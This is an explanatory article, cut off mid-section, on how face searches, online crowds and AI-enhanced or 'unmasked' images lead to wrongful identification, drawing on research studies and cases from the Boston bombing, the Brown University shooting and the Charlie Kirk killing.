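# Face recognition, generative AI and wrongful identification in active investigations

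## How an unknown face is given a name

When a camera records a crime and nobody at the scene knows the person in the picture, police try to identify that person using photograph databases, face recognition software, witnesses and tips. Members of the public also try, on social media and discussion boards. Both groups can now use generative AI, programs that produce new text or images, to sharpen a blurred face, draw in the part that a mask hides, or suggest who the person might be. These methods sometimes yield the right name within hours. They also lead to wrongful identification, in which police, the press or the public name or treat an innocent person as the perpetrator.

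### The police route

An officer or analyst first takes a still from the footage that shows the face. This still is the probe image, the picture of the unknown person that goes into the software. The software compares it with a gallery, a database of known faces such as arrest photographs or driver's license pictures. Comparing one probe image with every face in a gallery is a face search. (A phone that unlocks for its owner does something more limited, since it compares one face with one stored face.)

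During the search, the software reduces each face to a list of numbers called a template, then calculates a similarity score that measures how close two templates are. An operator can set a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*). A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The scale of the scores is arbitrary. ArcFace, a face-matching method that researchers often use, gives scores from −1 to 1, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses an ArcFace threshold of 0.356 to get a false match rate of one in 10,000. A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person, so a score of 0.356 does not mean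 a 36% chance. The number of false matches in a search depends on the number of faces in the gallery as well as the threshold.

In an investigation, the software usually returns a candidate list, which ranks the gallery faces with the highest scores. The top face is the rank-one candidate. An analyst looks through the list and may choose one face as an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but does not establish the person's identity. Detectives may then put that person's photograph into a photo lineup, usually six pictures in the United States, and ask a witness whether the culprit appears. The other pictures show fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the person from the candidate list, the police may decide that they have probable cause, the level of justification that the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

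The case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, shows how much can go wrong before a witness is involved. Merino and colleagues reconstruct the search from court documents. The analyst judged the probe image to be poor but still searched with it against about 49 million photographs. Two recognition programs each returned 243 candidates. An expired license photograph of Williams ranked ninth on the first program's list. The second program did not return him at all, and neither program returned his current license photograph, which was also in the gallery. The analyst still found that Williams had several features in common with the person in the probe image and chose him as the lead.

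### The public route

The other route starts when the picture becomes public. Police may release it in an appeal, or a shop owner may post it first. Other accounts repost it, often without the date or the original wording, and people begin to suggest names. Such an attempt by members of the public to name an unknown person is called a crowd identification.

Some contributors recognize a neighbor or a colleague. Others name someone they have never met after comparing the still with profile pictures, uploading it to a face-search website, or showing it to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They may also try generative enhancement, in which an AI model adds detail to a blurred or partly hidden face by predicting what is likely to be there. In AI unmasking, the model invents the part of a face that a mask covers. Once a name spreads, strangers look up the person's employer and relatives,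 and harassment can follow, as it did for a student whom internet users wrongly accused after the December 2025 shooting at Brown University.

The two routes meet at several points. Police publish a picture in an appeal, and the crowd sends back names as tips. Detectives can then put a photograph of the person named straight into a lineup without running a face search, and a witness may already have seen that photograph online. "Person of interest" has no fixed legal meaning and covers anyone the police want to speak to, but many readers take it to mean suspect. If police then confirm that they are looking into a name, people may treat the inquiry as proof and send in the same name again, so tips that all go back to one post look as if they came from many sources.

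### Three different questions

On both routes, people tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the faces look alike, whether they belong to the same person, and whether that person committed the act.

A similarity score addresses only the first question. Two people can look very much alike, and two pictures of one person can look quite different, so likeness is evidence of identity but not proof. Identity doesn't prove guilt either. The man in the still may be a customer who left before the theft, or someone who ran because everyone else was running. An arrest requires an answer to the third question, but most of the methods described so far were built to answer the first. When an officer says that the software "matched" someone, the officer may mean any of the three, so a listener has to ask which.

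### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People can mostly answer the second question by looking when they know the face, but they do much worse with strangers. *Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011) reports a well-known experiment that measured this gap. The researchers gave 20 British students a shuffled deck of 40 photographs and asked them to make one pile for each person. The deck held 20 pictures each of two Dutch celebrities whom the students did not know. All the pictures came from the internet, so lighting, camera and expression varied much as they do in life. The correct number of piles was 2, but the students made between 3 and 16, with a median of 7.5. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both women sorted the deck, almost all of them did so perfectly.

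The students mostly erred by splitting one woman into several people. On average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. People who don't know a face don't know how much it varies from picture to picture, so they cannot tell which differences come from the camera and which from the person. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that people rarely notice this problem because someone who fails to recognize a stranger on a second meeting assumes that this is a new person, and nobody corrects the mistake.

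Familiarity helps people recognise faces even in poor footage. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed people clips from a cheap security camera at the entrance to a university building, then asked them to pick out the lecturers they had seen from good photographs. Students of those lecturers did very well. Students from other departments did poorly, as did 20 police officers with an average of 13.5 years of service. A second experiment tested whether people who knew the lecturers were recognising them by their clothes or walk. Hiding the body or gait reduced accuracy slightly, but hiding the head reduced it greatly, so they were using the face.

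However, Lerer and a co-author, reviewing research for defense lawyers, report that people who know someone only slightly or moderately are highly prone to error when they name that person from footage. A sister's tip is therefore likely to be more reliable than a former classmate's, even if both callers say they know the man in the footage.

Most official checks involve unfamiliar faces. Psychologists call an analyst's comparison of two photographs of strangers face matching. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) puts the average observer's error rate on such tasks at 10 to 30%, depending on the test. *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features* (2025) cites an error rate of about 20% even among trained and experienced passport officers. A witness has a harder task, because they must compare a photograph with their memory of a stranger's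 face, perhaps seen briefly and under stress.

Poor images lower accuracy much more than they lower confidence. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people pairs of faces in which one picture was sharp and the other had low resolution. With 30 pixels between the pupils, participants were right 66.2% of the time. At 10 pixels, accuracy fell to 50.7%, close to chance, but their measured certainty fell only from 79.3% to 77.0%. An observer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the picture was good enough to judge.

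### Why a look-alike keeps passing the test

The students with the deck of cards rarely mistook the two women for the same person, but those women had not been chosen because they looked alike. A face search selects people who resemble the unknown face, which makes them harder to tell apart from the person being sought. Burton and colleagues describe a study in which supermarket cashiers checked shoppers against small photographs on credit cards. The cashiers caught 66% of the frauds when the photograph showed someone with no particular resemblance to the shopper, but only 36% when the researchers had chosen a look-alike.

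If the culprit is not in the gallery, the software can still rank every face, and an innocent person will come out on top. The law review article *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* contrasts this with DNA analysis, where too little material gives an inconclusive result, whereas an analyst with a list of faces may find a "match" even though the right person is not on it. The innocent person ranked first because they look like the culprit. The analyst, the detective and perhaps the witness then see the same likeness, and although each may be careful and honest, they are all observing what the search had already selected for.

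Checks based on resemblance are not independent, because an innocent person who passes one is more likely to pass the others. Suppose a guilty person is five times as likely as an innocent one to pass each of three checks. If the checks are independent, the guilty person is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times as likely to pass all three. If they all depend on the same resemblance, the figure may be little more than five, even though the case file lists three confirmations.

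Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured this effect on witnesses in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). Their student participants studied photographs of a man, took a short break and then viewed six pictures one at a time. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the man with the most similar other person that a face search could find. Participants wrongly picked this look-alike 8.2% of the time when he came from a gallery of 500 photographs, 8.7% with a gallery of 5,000, and 20.2% with about 24,000. A bigger gallery is more likely to contain a close resemblance.

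When the real man was in the lineup, participants picked him 54.9% of the time. They picked him about 6.7 times as often as they picked the look-alike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often as they picked the look-alike from the largest. The comparison is rough, because the lineups used partly different faces and the study included only eight target identities, but it gives some idea of how much a search can weaken later witness evidence. Police galleries are far larger than 24,000, and Argueta and colleagues expect a stronger effect there, although they did not test a gallery of that size.

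Checks by eye can catch some of the software's errors, because software and people rely on partly different features. Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained reviewers rejected most of the software's false matches, but fewer of them as the software rated the faces more alike. Problems arise when police use such a check in place of an investigation. Garvie (2023), writing for defense lawyers, gives examples. Before Nijeer Parks was wrongfully arrested, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot by eye. In the Williams case, detectives showed the lineup to a woman who had not seen the crime and had only watched the video. Evidence of this sort was often behind the wrongful arrests that have followed face searches, which numbered more than a dozen by the American Civil Liberties Union's 2026 count.

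Investigators can catch a mistaken match by looking for corroboration, which is evidence of guilt that does not depend on the person looking like the culprit. Examples include stolen goods in the person's home and phone records that place them at the scene. Checking alibis also helps, because an innocent look-alike is no more likely to fail the check than any other innocent person. But some facts that sound like corroboration only reflect the same resemblance. A man whom software selected for his face will probably also be about the right age and build, so a witness's description of "a heavyset man in his thirties" adds little.

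A crowd can make the same mistake without any software. When thousands of people search their memories and other people's profiles, they are in effect searching a very large gallery, and the name that spreads is likely to belong to whoever looks most like the picture. Side-by-side images then persuade each new viewer by the same resemblance that persuaded the first.

### What speed adds

In the first hours after a crime, a picture of a face may be almost the only evidence available. Anyone can compare two pictures in seconds, but phone records, laboratory results and alibi interviews take longer, so evidence that could clear a look-alike tends to arrive after that person has been named. Merino and colleagues note that in the early known wrongful arrests, police often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence at all.

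Haste also affects the comparison itself. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, and then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. Shorter viewing made people's initial answers less accurate and led them to switch answers more often, on 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds compared with 14.8% after 10. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors at 2 seconds, but there were only two such errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Having only seconds to view a face is also quite different from the pressure on a detective during a manhunt.

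Much of the pressure to name a wanted person quickly comes from public attention. Officials face demands to announce progress, and news outlets and online accounts compete to publish a name first. A picture of the person can reach millions of people, and the more people see it, the more of them will know someone who looks similar. Whoever corrects a wrong name may not control the copies already circulating. Even if detectives correct the mistake the same day, it may already have done lasting harm to the person named.

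### The order of the work

The decisions in such a case follow roughly this order. The public sends in names, and someone has to judge how credible each one is. Sharpened or unmasked pictures and answers from AI assistants often come with the names and need the same scrutiny. Police decide whether to issue their own appeal and how to correct it if it misleads. They may run a face search, have a person review the candidates, and show one of them to a witness. Before an arrest, someone has to check the facts that do not depend on the face. Courts, legislatures and police departments set the rules for these steps, while online platforms and AI companies influence how easily a wrong name arises and how far it spreads.

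## Weighing a name put forward by the public

A moderator, editor or detective who receives a name from a stranger usually has no better view of the culprit's face than the stranger had, but can ask how the stranger arrived at the name. Two manhunts that each led to false accusations against a student at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, show how important the answer is.

### Boston, April 2013

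At 2:49 p.m. on April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. Internet users began searching photographs of the scene for people with suspicious bags. The *New York Post* then ran a front-page photograph of two teenage runners under the headline "Bag Men". The Arizona radio station KNAU (2013) reported that the teenagers had nothing to do with the attack and had drawn public attention because hundreds of amateur sleuths had pored over their pictures.

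The FBI released photographs and video of two suspects at 5:10 p.m. on April 18. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown student, had been missing since March 16, and his family had been publicizing his disappearance. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues report in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014) that a former high school classmate tweeted at 7:39 p.m. that Tripathi looked like the second suspect. Users of the discussion site Reddit took up the idea, and early the next morning someone there posted the two faces side by side, according to WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013).

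Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., people sent only one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative. At about 2:43 a.m., during the police chase, a Twitter user wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Tweets repeating the false claim rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes before 3 a.m.

The police had identified neither Mulugeta nor Tripathi. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had spelled out a surname on the police radio, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a matter unrelated to the bombing. Nobody on the radio had mentioned Tripathi.

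Between 3 and 4 a.m. Tripathi's sister missed 58 calls. Reporters from large news organizations left voicemails through the night, and one told her as fact that her brother had been identified on the police scanner as a potential suspect. Her mother kept wanting to answer in case Sunil was calling. NBC announced at 5:16 a.m. that he was not a suspect, but speculation continued, as Philadelphia magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber* recounts. Shortly before 6:45 a.m. the FBI named the real suspects, brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi had killed himself on March 16, a month before the bombing, but nobody found his body until April 23. Nieman Lab reported that Reddit's general manager apologized for what he called a "witch hunt".

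### Brown University, December 2025

Just after 4 p.m. on Saturday, December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine others in a Brown University engineering building, then walked into the surrounding streets. He wore a medical-type mask, which made face recognition software of little use. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 30 minutes, students on the anonymous message board Sidechat were falsely posting that police had caught him. When news outlets named a man police had detained and then released, social media users circulated photographs of someone else with the same name.

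Police published stills and video clips of the man they were looking for. On Monday, December 15, two people who had seen the appeals or the news wrote posts that led to very different inquiries.

An anonymous account on X, formerly Twitter, put a police picture of the gunman beside photographs of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown. McCarthy reports in *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe* that within hours Kharbouch's picture and email address had spread across social media, and people were comparing his body and walk with the footage. Users noticed that Brown web pages mentioning him had disappeared and treated this as evidence of a cover-up. Some posts falsely stated that police had identified him as the suspect. A member of a local agency working on the case told McCarthy's news agency, AFP, that Kharbouch had never been a person of interest. By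 then he was receiving what he described as "non-stop death threats and hate speech".

The other post appeared on Reddit's Providence forum. Its author, known publicly only as John, urged police to look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental. He wrote that he had seen the wanted man unlock the car, approach it, back away and lock it again. He found this odd, so he went to look at the car himself. In the post, he named the street and the stretch of it where the car had been parked.

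The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) describes how detectives used the Reddit post. An anonymous source sent it to the tip center on Tuesday, December 16. None of the videos released by then showed a grey Nissan or a Florida plate. Detectives went back through their footage and found a grey-blue Nissan sedan. On Wednesday they published stills of an unknown man who had met the suspect in the street before the shooting. That evening John walked up to officers and said he had written the post. He estimated he had stood two feet from the suspect, according to Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*.

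License-plate cameras had recorded the car 14 times. Investigators traced the plate to a rental office in Boston, and the rental record led them to Claudio Neves Valente, 48, who had studied physics at Brown in 2000 and 2001. Video from the rental office on November 17 showed him in the same two-tone jacket the gunman wore. On Thursday, December 18, police found him dead in a New Hampshire storage facility. His DNA matched DNA on ballistic evidence from the classroom building, and a gun found near his body matched the shell casings.

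### Why the car was a better lead than the face

John reported something he had seen himself and explained how he came to see it, and he did not have to recognize anyone. Detectives could also have found his account to be wrong by looking for a grey Nissan near that corner and not finding one, but they could not test a claim that a masked man resembles a student in this way.

The detail about the car also gave detectives reason to believe that John had been there. Police had not published it, so he could not have taken it from the news, and the footage confirmed it. The evidence that followed (the plate, the rental record, the jacket and the DNA) did not depend on Neves Valente's face either.

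John posted his tip where the gunman, who was already switching license plates, could have read it and abandoned the car. But the post didn't name anyone, so a mistake about the Nissan would have wasted some of the detectives' time and probably done no one else much harm. If John had included a full plate number, strangers might have tried to trace the driver. A private call to the tip line would have avoided both risks.

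The advice to leave out names applies to public posts. A woman who recognizes her brother in a still image released by police should give his name to the tip line. She can also tell detectives when she last saw him and what he was wearing, details they can follow up.

John, the most important witness in the case, could easily have become a target for an online crowd looking for someone who seemed out of place. Shea (2026), in *Brown external review identifies security, leadership gaps in mass shooting response*, reports that the review describes him as a homeless man who had frequently trespassed in the building where the shooting took place. Cameras had also filmed him with the gunman less than two hours before the attack.

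### How a false name takes hold

A crowd can only choose among people whose pictures it can find. Tripathi's picture was circulating because his family was looking for him. Kharbouch appeared on university pages and in video of a protest. Neves Valente had left Brown more than twenty years earlier, so even a careful search of its current students would have missed him. If one man in a thousand could pass for a masked figure in a grainy clip, people who look through 10,000 men's profiles will find about ten who could, whether or not the culprit is among them.

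Prejudice and politics then help determine which look-alike people settle on. Axios' *Influencers play detective* reports that popular right-wing accounts treated Kharbouch's Palestinian identity and his outspokenness on Gaza as suspicious in themselves. Some added amateur "gait analysis", comparing his walk at a protest with the gunman's. Police had also noted a distinctive walk, but as a feature shared by clips of the suspect from the day of the shooting. Using a walk to pick a stranger out of the population is a much bolder inference. Earlier that month the conservative website The Blaze had retracted a story that relied on gait analysis to falsely name a former law enforcement officer as the person who planted pipe bombs in Washington before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

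In both cases people took absence as a sign of guilt, because Tripathi's disappearance seemed to fit a man in hiding and the removal of Kharbouch's web pages seemed to fit a cover-up. Kharbouch's lawyers, in Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), say that the pages came down after influencers had begun attacking him, as a standard precaution when strangers are spreading someone's personal details. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *Brown University shooting*, Cercone (2025) could not establish when the pages disappeared. If the lawyers are right, the accusation led to the removal that people then used as evidence for it. Even if they are wrong about the timing, a missing page is weak evidence of guilt, since a university has many innocent reasons to remove one.

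Police checks can feed a rumor in the same way. Kharbouch's lawyers answered the authorities' questions about where he had been on the day of the shooting. Detectives could hardly ignore a name so many people were repeating. But Jack Posobiec, a conservative commentator, told his followers on X that a source had confirmed Providence police were looking into the student.

A claim about likeness often turns into a claim about what the police know. The classmate in 2013 said that Tripathi resembled a suspect; seven hours later a stranger said that the police had named him. Posts about Kharbouch changed in the same way within a day or so. This change matters because readers can judge a resemblance for themselves, and perhaps reject it, but cannot check what someone heard on a police radio. The Twitter figures from Boston suggest that people pass on claims about what the police know much more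 readily than claims about likeness, although the chase that night had also drawn a far larger audience.

Prominent accounts then bring the name to people who would never have seen the first post. Cercone found that End Wokeness, an X account with nearly four million followers, had asked why Brown had removed Kharbouch from its website, and that the influencers Benny Johnson and Laura Loomer told their millions of followers about the deleted pages. The billionaire Bill Ackman and Harmeet Dhillon, a US assistant attorney general, also amplified the story. Many such statements came as questions or with a disclaimer, which may protect the speaker but still tells the audience whom to harass. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, quotes a television host who named Kharbouch while saying "I'm not saying he's the shooter". After police had named Neves Valente, the account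 that started the accusation told Kharbouch, "I never said it was you."

Benjamin Brody, a 22-year-old Californian, sued Elon Musk for defamation in 2023 over posts that Musk had boosted on X, Fortune (2023) reported. The posts falsely placed Brody at a confrontation involving far-right protesters, and he said he was harassed after Musk boosted them.

Even a correct name can lead a crowd to the wrong person. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, October 2026) describes a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania who received threats because he had the same first and last name as a man accused in a lawsuit over an alleged rape at Cornell University. The student had never attended Cornell. Strangers found his phone number and also threatened his friends and family.

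### Whether the crowd corrects itself

Some researchers once hoped that social media users would catch false rumors on their own. A study of Twitter after the 2010 Chile earthquake found about as many tweets denying false rumors as affirming them. Starbird and colleagues tested whether users corrected false rumors after the Boston bombing. They collected about 10.6 million tweets containing words such as "boston" or "bomb", sent between April 15 and April 21, 2013. They chose three rumors known to be false and sorted the tweets about each by whether they spread it, corrected it or did neither.

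| False rumor | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of eight died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| Navy SEALs or private security contractors were behind the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections usually increased when the rumor did, but later and to a much lower peak. Starbird and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of all retweets came within an hour of the original tweet, so a correction two hours later reaches many people who have already passed the claim on.

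The Tripathi rumor had the best ratio of the three, and corrections had begun to overtake it even before the FBI named the Tsarnaevs. The FBI's announcement then ended most of the spread within a few hours. But the five-to-one ratio makes the night itself look better than it was, because many of the correcting tweets came after the rumor had faded, from people discussing the lessons of the mistake. During the hour when reporters were calling Tripathi's sister, the ratio was probably much worse.

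The study counted tweets, not how many people read or believed them, and its totals are incomplete because the collection had outages and was capped at 50 tweets a second at busy times. It also covers only one platform in 2013. Axios reports that corrections by influencers are still very rare and seldom spread as far as the original claims, but it gives no counts for the Brown case.

A correction can also repeat part of the error. On the morning after the Tripathi rumor, the New Statesman (2013) reported that the Boston police had been "mistaken", which cleared Tripathi but repeated the false claim that the police had named him.

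### What the public does well

During the Brown manhunt, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, a former state attorney general, argued that investigators did not need uninformed people's theories and told online speculators to "just shut up". He feared they would jam the tip lines. An independent review by the Police Executive Research Forum, a police research organization, gives some support to his worry about volume. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that tips inundated officials, who at first had no system that could grow to handle them. A false name takes up investigators' time even if none of them believes it.

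Yet the same investigation had stalled until a member of the public described the car. Providence had dozens of cameras that could read license plates, and they had recorded the Nissan repeatedly, but nobody knew which of thousands of vehicles to look for. Once detectives had a description, the cameras helped them narrow the search to two vehicles. O'Brien (2025), in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, quotes the chief moderator of the Providence forum, who thought a person who is in an area all the time will often notice more than "a random camera". John saw a man behaving strangely around a car, while trees blocked the view of the parked Nissan in some of the footage.

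The forum's users and moderators also helped. Other users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said he did. The chief moderator remembered the Boston case and wanted to avoid another witch hunt, and the forum stayed largely free of harmful accusations. Liza Potts, a Michigan State University professor who studied the online response to the Boston bombing, told O'Brien that Reddit now seems to be "getting it right more than not". That is an expert's impression, and nobody in these accounts counted how many of the public's names and tips were right. Successes and disasters also get more coverage than ordinary tips that lead nowhere.

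Crowds can also gather and check information without naming anyone. Brown students on Sidechat asked one another for sources, and some maintained a document of verified information that grew to 28 pages. In Boston, Reddit users transcribed police radio traffic, and the freelance photojournalist Marcus DiPaola told CJR that their work led him to an FBI search and a National Guard staging area. Transcribing radio traffic also produced the Mulugeta error, so although the transcripts could help a photojournalist decide where to go, they were a dangerous source for a suspect's name.

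Investigators can get more useful help from the public by choosing what to ask for. After a shooting injured eight people in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, in September 2026, the FBI asked for photographs taken in the city that night (Duggins, 2026, *FBI hopes tip line will lead to clues to Tuscaloosa shooting incident*). People who were there can send photographs without guessing who fired.

### What to do with a name

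The following procedure is based on the failures and successes above, not on a controlled trial. A moderator will seldom get past the first few steps and does not need to, because police are better placed to do the rest.

1. Save the message with its author and time, then keep the name from spreading. A moderator should take it out of public view and direct the sender to the official tip line. An editor should keep it off the newsroom's accounts and its reporters' personal ones. A tip-line officer should log it without telling callers that police are looking into anyone.

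2. Ask how the sender knows. Someone who saw the event, or who knows the person in the picture well, deserves a prompt call back. Someone who compared two photographs has offered a resemblance, and an officer should rank the tip accordingly. This applies equally if an AI tool made the comparison or sharpened the picture.

3. Find the earliest version of the claim. Two hundred messages that go back to one post count as one source. If the claim is that police have named someone, get confirmation from an official who is authorized to give it. Radio chatter and an unnamed "source" on X do not count.

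4. Set aside whatever the accusation could itself have caused, such as a deleted profile, a refusal to answer the phone, a lawyer's involvement or a police inquiry. Set aside the person's ethnicity, religion and politics as well.

5. Establish which person the name belongs to. A date of birth, an address or a link to the place can separate two people with the same name. A photograph from a web search can't do that reliably.

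6. Look for a detail that has nothing to do with appearance and that someone can check, preferably against material the public has not seen. Start with facts that could clear the person, such as a work shift or a train journey at the time of the crime. An officer can do this discreetly. A reporter who has only a rumor should call the police, and should not call the family at three in the morning.

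7. Record the decision and the reason for it. An editor who has found only resemblance and repetition should not publish the name, even as a question or in a story about the rumor. An officer who passes the name to a detective should state what it rests on, so that the detective does not mistake a popular look-alike for someone whom several witnesses recognized. If there is an immediate threat to life, the officer may have to send it on before finishing these checks, and the note should say which ones remain. When police rule someone out, the log should show that too, so that the next caller with the same name does not restart the inquiry.

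## Judging an image that AI has sharpened or unmasked

When members of the public suggest a name, they often include a clear portrait that an AI model generated from a blurred or masked face in the footage. The portrait looks better than anything the police have released, but it is usually worse evidence than the original image. The model adds detail based on patterns in other people's faces, and a viewer cannot separate that detail from what the camera recorded.

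### How a model fills in a face

Generative enhancement mostly takes two forms. Super-resolution turns a small or blurred face into a large, sharp one. Inpainting replaces a chosen region, such as the area under a mask, and is supposed to leave the rest unchanged.

To build a super-resolution model, developers collect sharp photographs of faces, shrink or blur them, and train the model to produce the sharp version from the poor one. After many thousands of examples, the model can add the eyelashes, skin texture and lip edges that usually go with a given pattern of blur. Many current tools use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the poor image, until a clean face remains. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 steps for each face.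 Because the starting noise is random, running the tool twice on the same picture can produce somewhat different faces.

Inpainting models learn in a similar way. Developers hide part of a face, and the model learns to fill the gap with something that looks natural beside the visible part. When someone asks the model to remove a mask, it fills the gap with a nose, mouth and chin that would suit the visible eyes, based on the faces in its training data.

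Even a perfect model could not recover the one true face from a very small picture. A face 16 pixels wide and 16 high has 256 pixels, and an output of 256 by 256 has 65,536, so the model must turn each original pixel into a block of 256. But in the simplest kind of shrinking, each original pixel records only the average brightness of its block.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and one block on the cheek averages 120. The skin there may be an even 120, or it may be 124 with a dark scar, one pixel wide and 60 in brightness, running down the block. Both give the same average, because (240 × 124 + 16 × 60) ÷ 256 = 120. The scar could run down any of the block's 16 columns without changing that average. If ten blocks each contain such a line, 16¹⁰ large pictures, more than a trillion, shrink to exactly the same small one.

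Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-posed, meaning here that the data fit many solutions. The small picture supplies 256 equations for 65,536 unknowns. A model can rule out most of the solutions because they do not look like faces, but those that remain can still belong to different people. Bayes' rule shows what chooses among them:

P(face | small picture) ∝ P(small picture | face) × P(face)

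The first factor on the right is the same for every face that shrinks exactly to the small picture, so these faces can be ranked only by the second factor, how common such a face is. The model estimates this from its training photographs. The most likely output is therefore a face without the scar, even though the scar might have been the best clue to the person's identity.

Shrinking the enhanced face back to the original's size and comparing the two can expose a bad result. Passing this test proves little, since many wrong faces would pass too. The test is useless for a masked face because the camera recorded nothing of the hidden skin. The model fills in that area using only indirect clues, such as the eyes, the skin tone and the outline of the cloth.

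### Changes that keep to what the camera recorded

Brightening a dark frame applies a fixed rule to every pixel, such as adding 40 to its value. It involves no guessing of this kind, so anyone who has the original can repeat the step and get the same result. Brightening can reveal a tattoo that the camera recorded in deep shadow, but it cannot add one that the camera missed. Too much brightening can destroy detail, because every value that would pass 255 becomes plain white.

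Combining several frames of a video can add real information. If the person moves slightly between frames, the pixels record slightly different parts of the face, so each new 16 by 16 frame supplies up to 256 new measurements. Ideally, 256 frames would supply as many measurements as the large picture has pixels. Real footage supplies far fewer, because faces turn, expressions change and compression removes detail. Frames that record the same points still help, because averaging 16 of them cuts random noise to about a quarter.

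Some newer tools combine real frames and fill in learned detail. Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, built a model that pools the facial features from several pictures of a person before sharpening any of them. Its output scored 0.674 for similarity to the real face when it had a single 32 by 32 pixel picture, and 0.792 when it had two. The second picture reduced how much the model had to infer, but the output still contained detail that neither picture had recorded.

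An investigator who receives an "enhanced" image should ask how it was made, because people online may use that word for either a brightened frame or a generated portrait.

### Whether an unmasked face can identify anyone

*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports a large-scale study of whether faces unmasked by commercial AI reliably match the real people. Cooper and Farid conducted the study after social media users circulated an unmasked picture of a federal agent, and they concluded that the method is not suitable for identification.

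A face that AI has unmasked can look somewhat like the real person even if the tool got the hidden half wrong, because a mask leaves the eyes and forehead visible. Someone who recognizes those parts may assume the tool also got the rest right.

An AI tool can produce a different face each time it unmasks the same picture, so a person using one at home may try several times and post the most convincing result. If that person already has a suspect in mind, the result they choose is likely to be the one that looks most like the suspect.

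The greater danger to an innocent person is that an unmasked face matches someone other than the person pictured. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes AI-generated faces as unusually average and symmetrical, and an average face may resemble more strangers than a distinctive one does.

Newer models may come closer to the real face, but only through better predictions of which features usually go with a given pair of eyes, or because their training data included photographs of that person. Such photographs are plentiful for a famous politician, but probably not for an unknown man in a mask.

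### Utah, Minneapolis and Idaho

On September 10, 2025, someone shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI released security-camera pictures of a person of interest in a cap and sunglasses. Only one of the six pictures it issued before an arrest showed the face from the front, according to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025).

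X users asked Grok to enhance the pictures. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that the results showed a different person. Grok had turned the flag and eagle on the shirt into a white patch of random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, it produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of the enhanced pictures and later corrected its post.

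Another X account posted a crisp video of the man, along with the FBI's tip-line number. Miller (2025), in *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video of Person Sought*, noted that the man in this video had a rounder face and rounder shoulders than the man in the real footage, and that the graphic on his shirt did not match. The video also had the sound of hard soles, although the man on camera seemed to be wearing sneakers. The account admitted that the video was AI-generated but said it "helps enhance" the real pictures.

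The false pictures caused a second error after the arrest. On September 12, authorities released a booking photograph of Tyler Robinson, 22, whom they accused of the killing. People compared it with the AI versions, saw a different mouth, chin and ears, and argued that the FBI had the wrong man. The faces did differ, but a model had generated one of them. A generated picture can therefore lead people to wrongly accuse or wrongly clear someone.

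On January 7, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos, so X users asked Grok to remove it. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one image in which the man held a phone in one hand and pointed with the other. In other versions, he was smiling or had both hands on the phone. By the next morning, people were sharing such images with the name Steve Grove.

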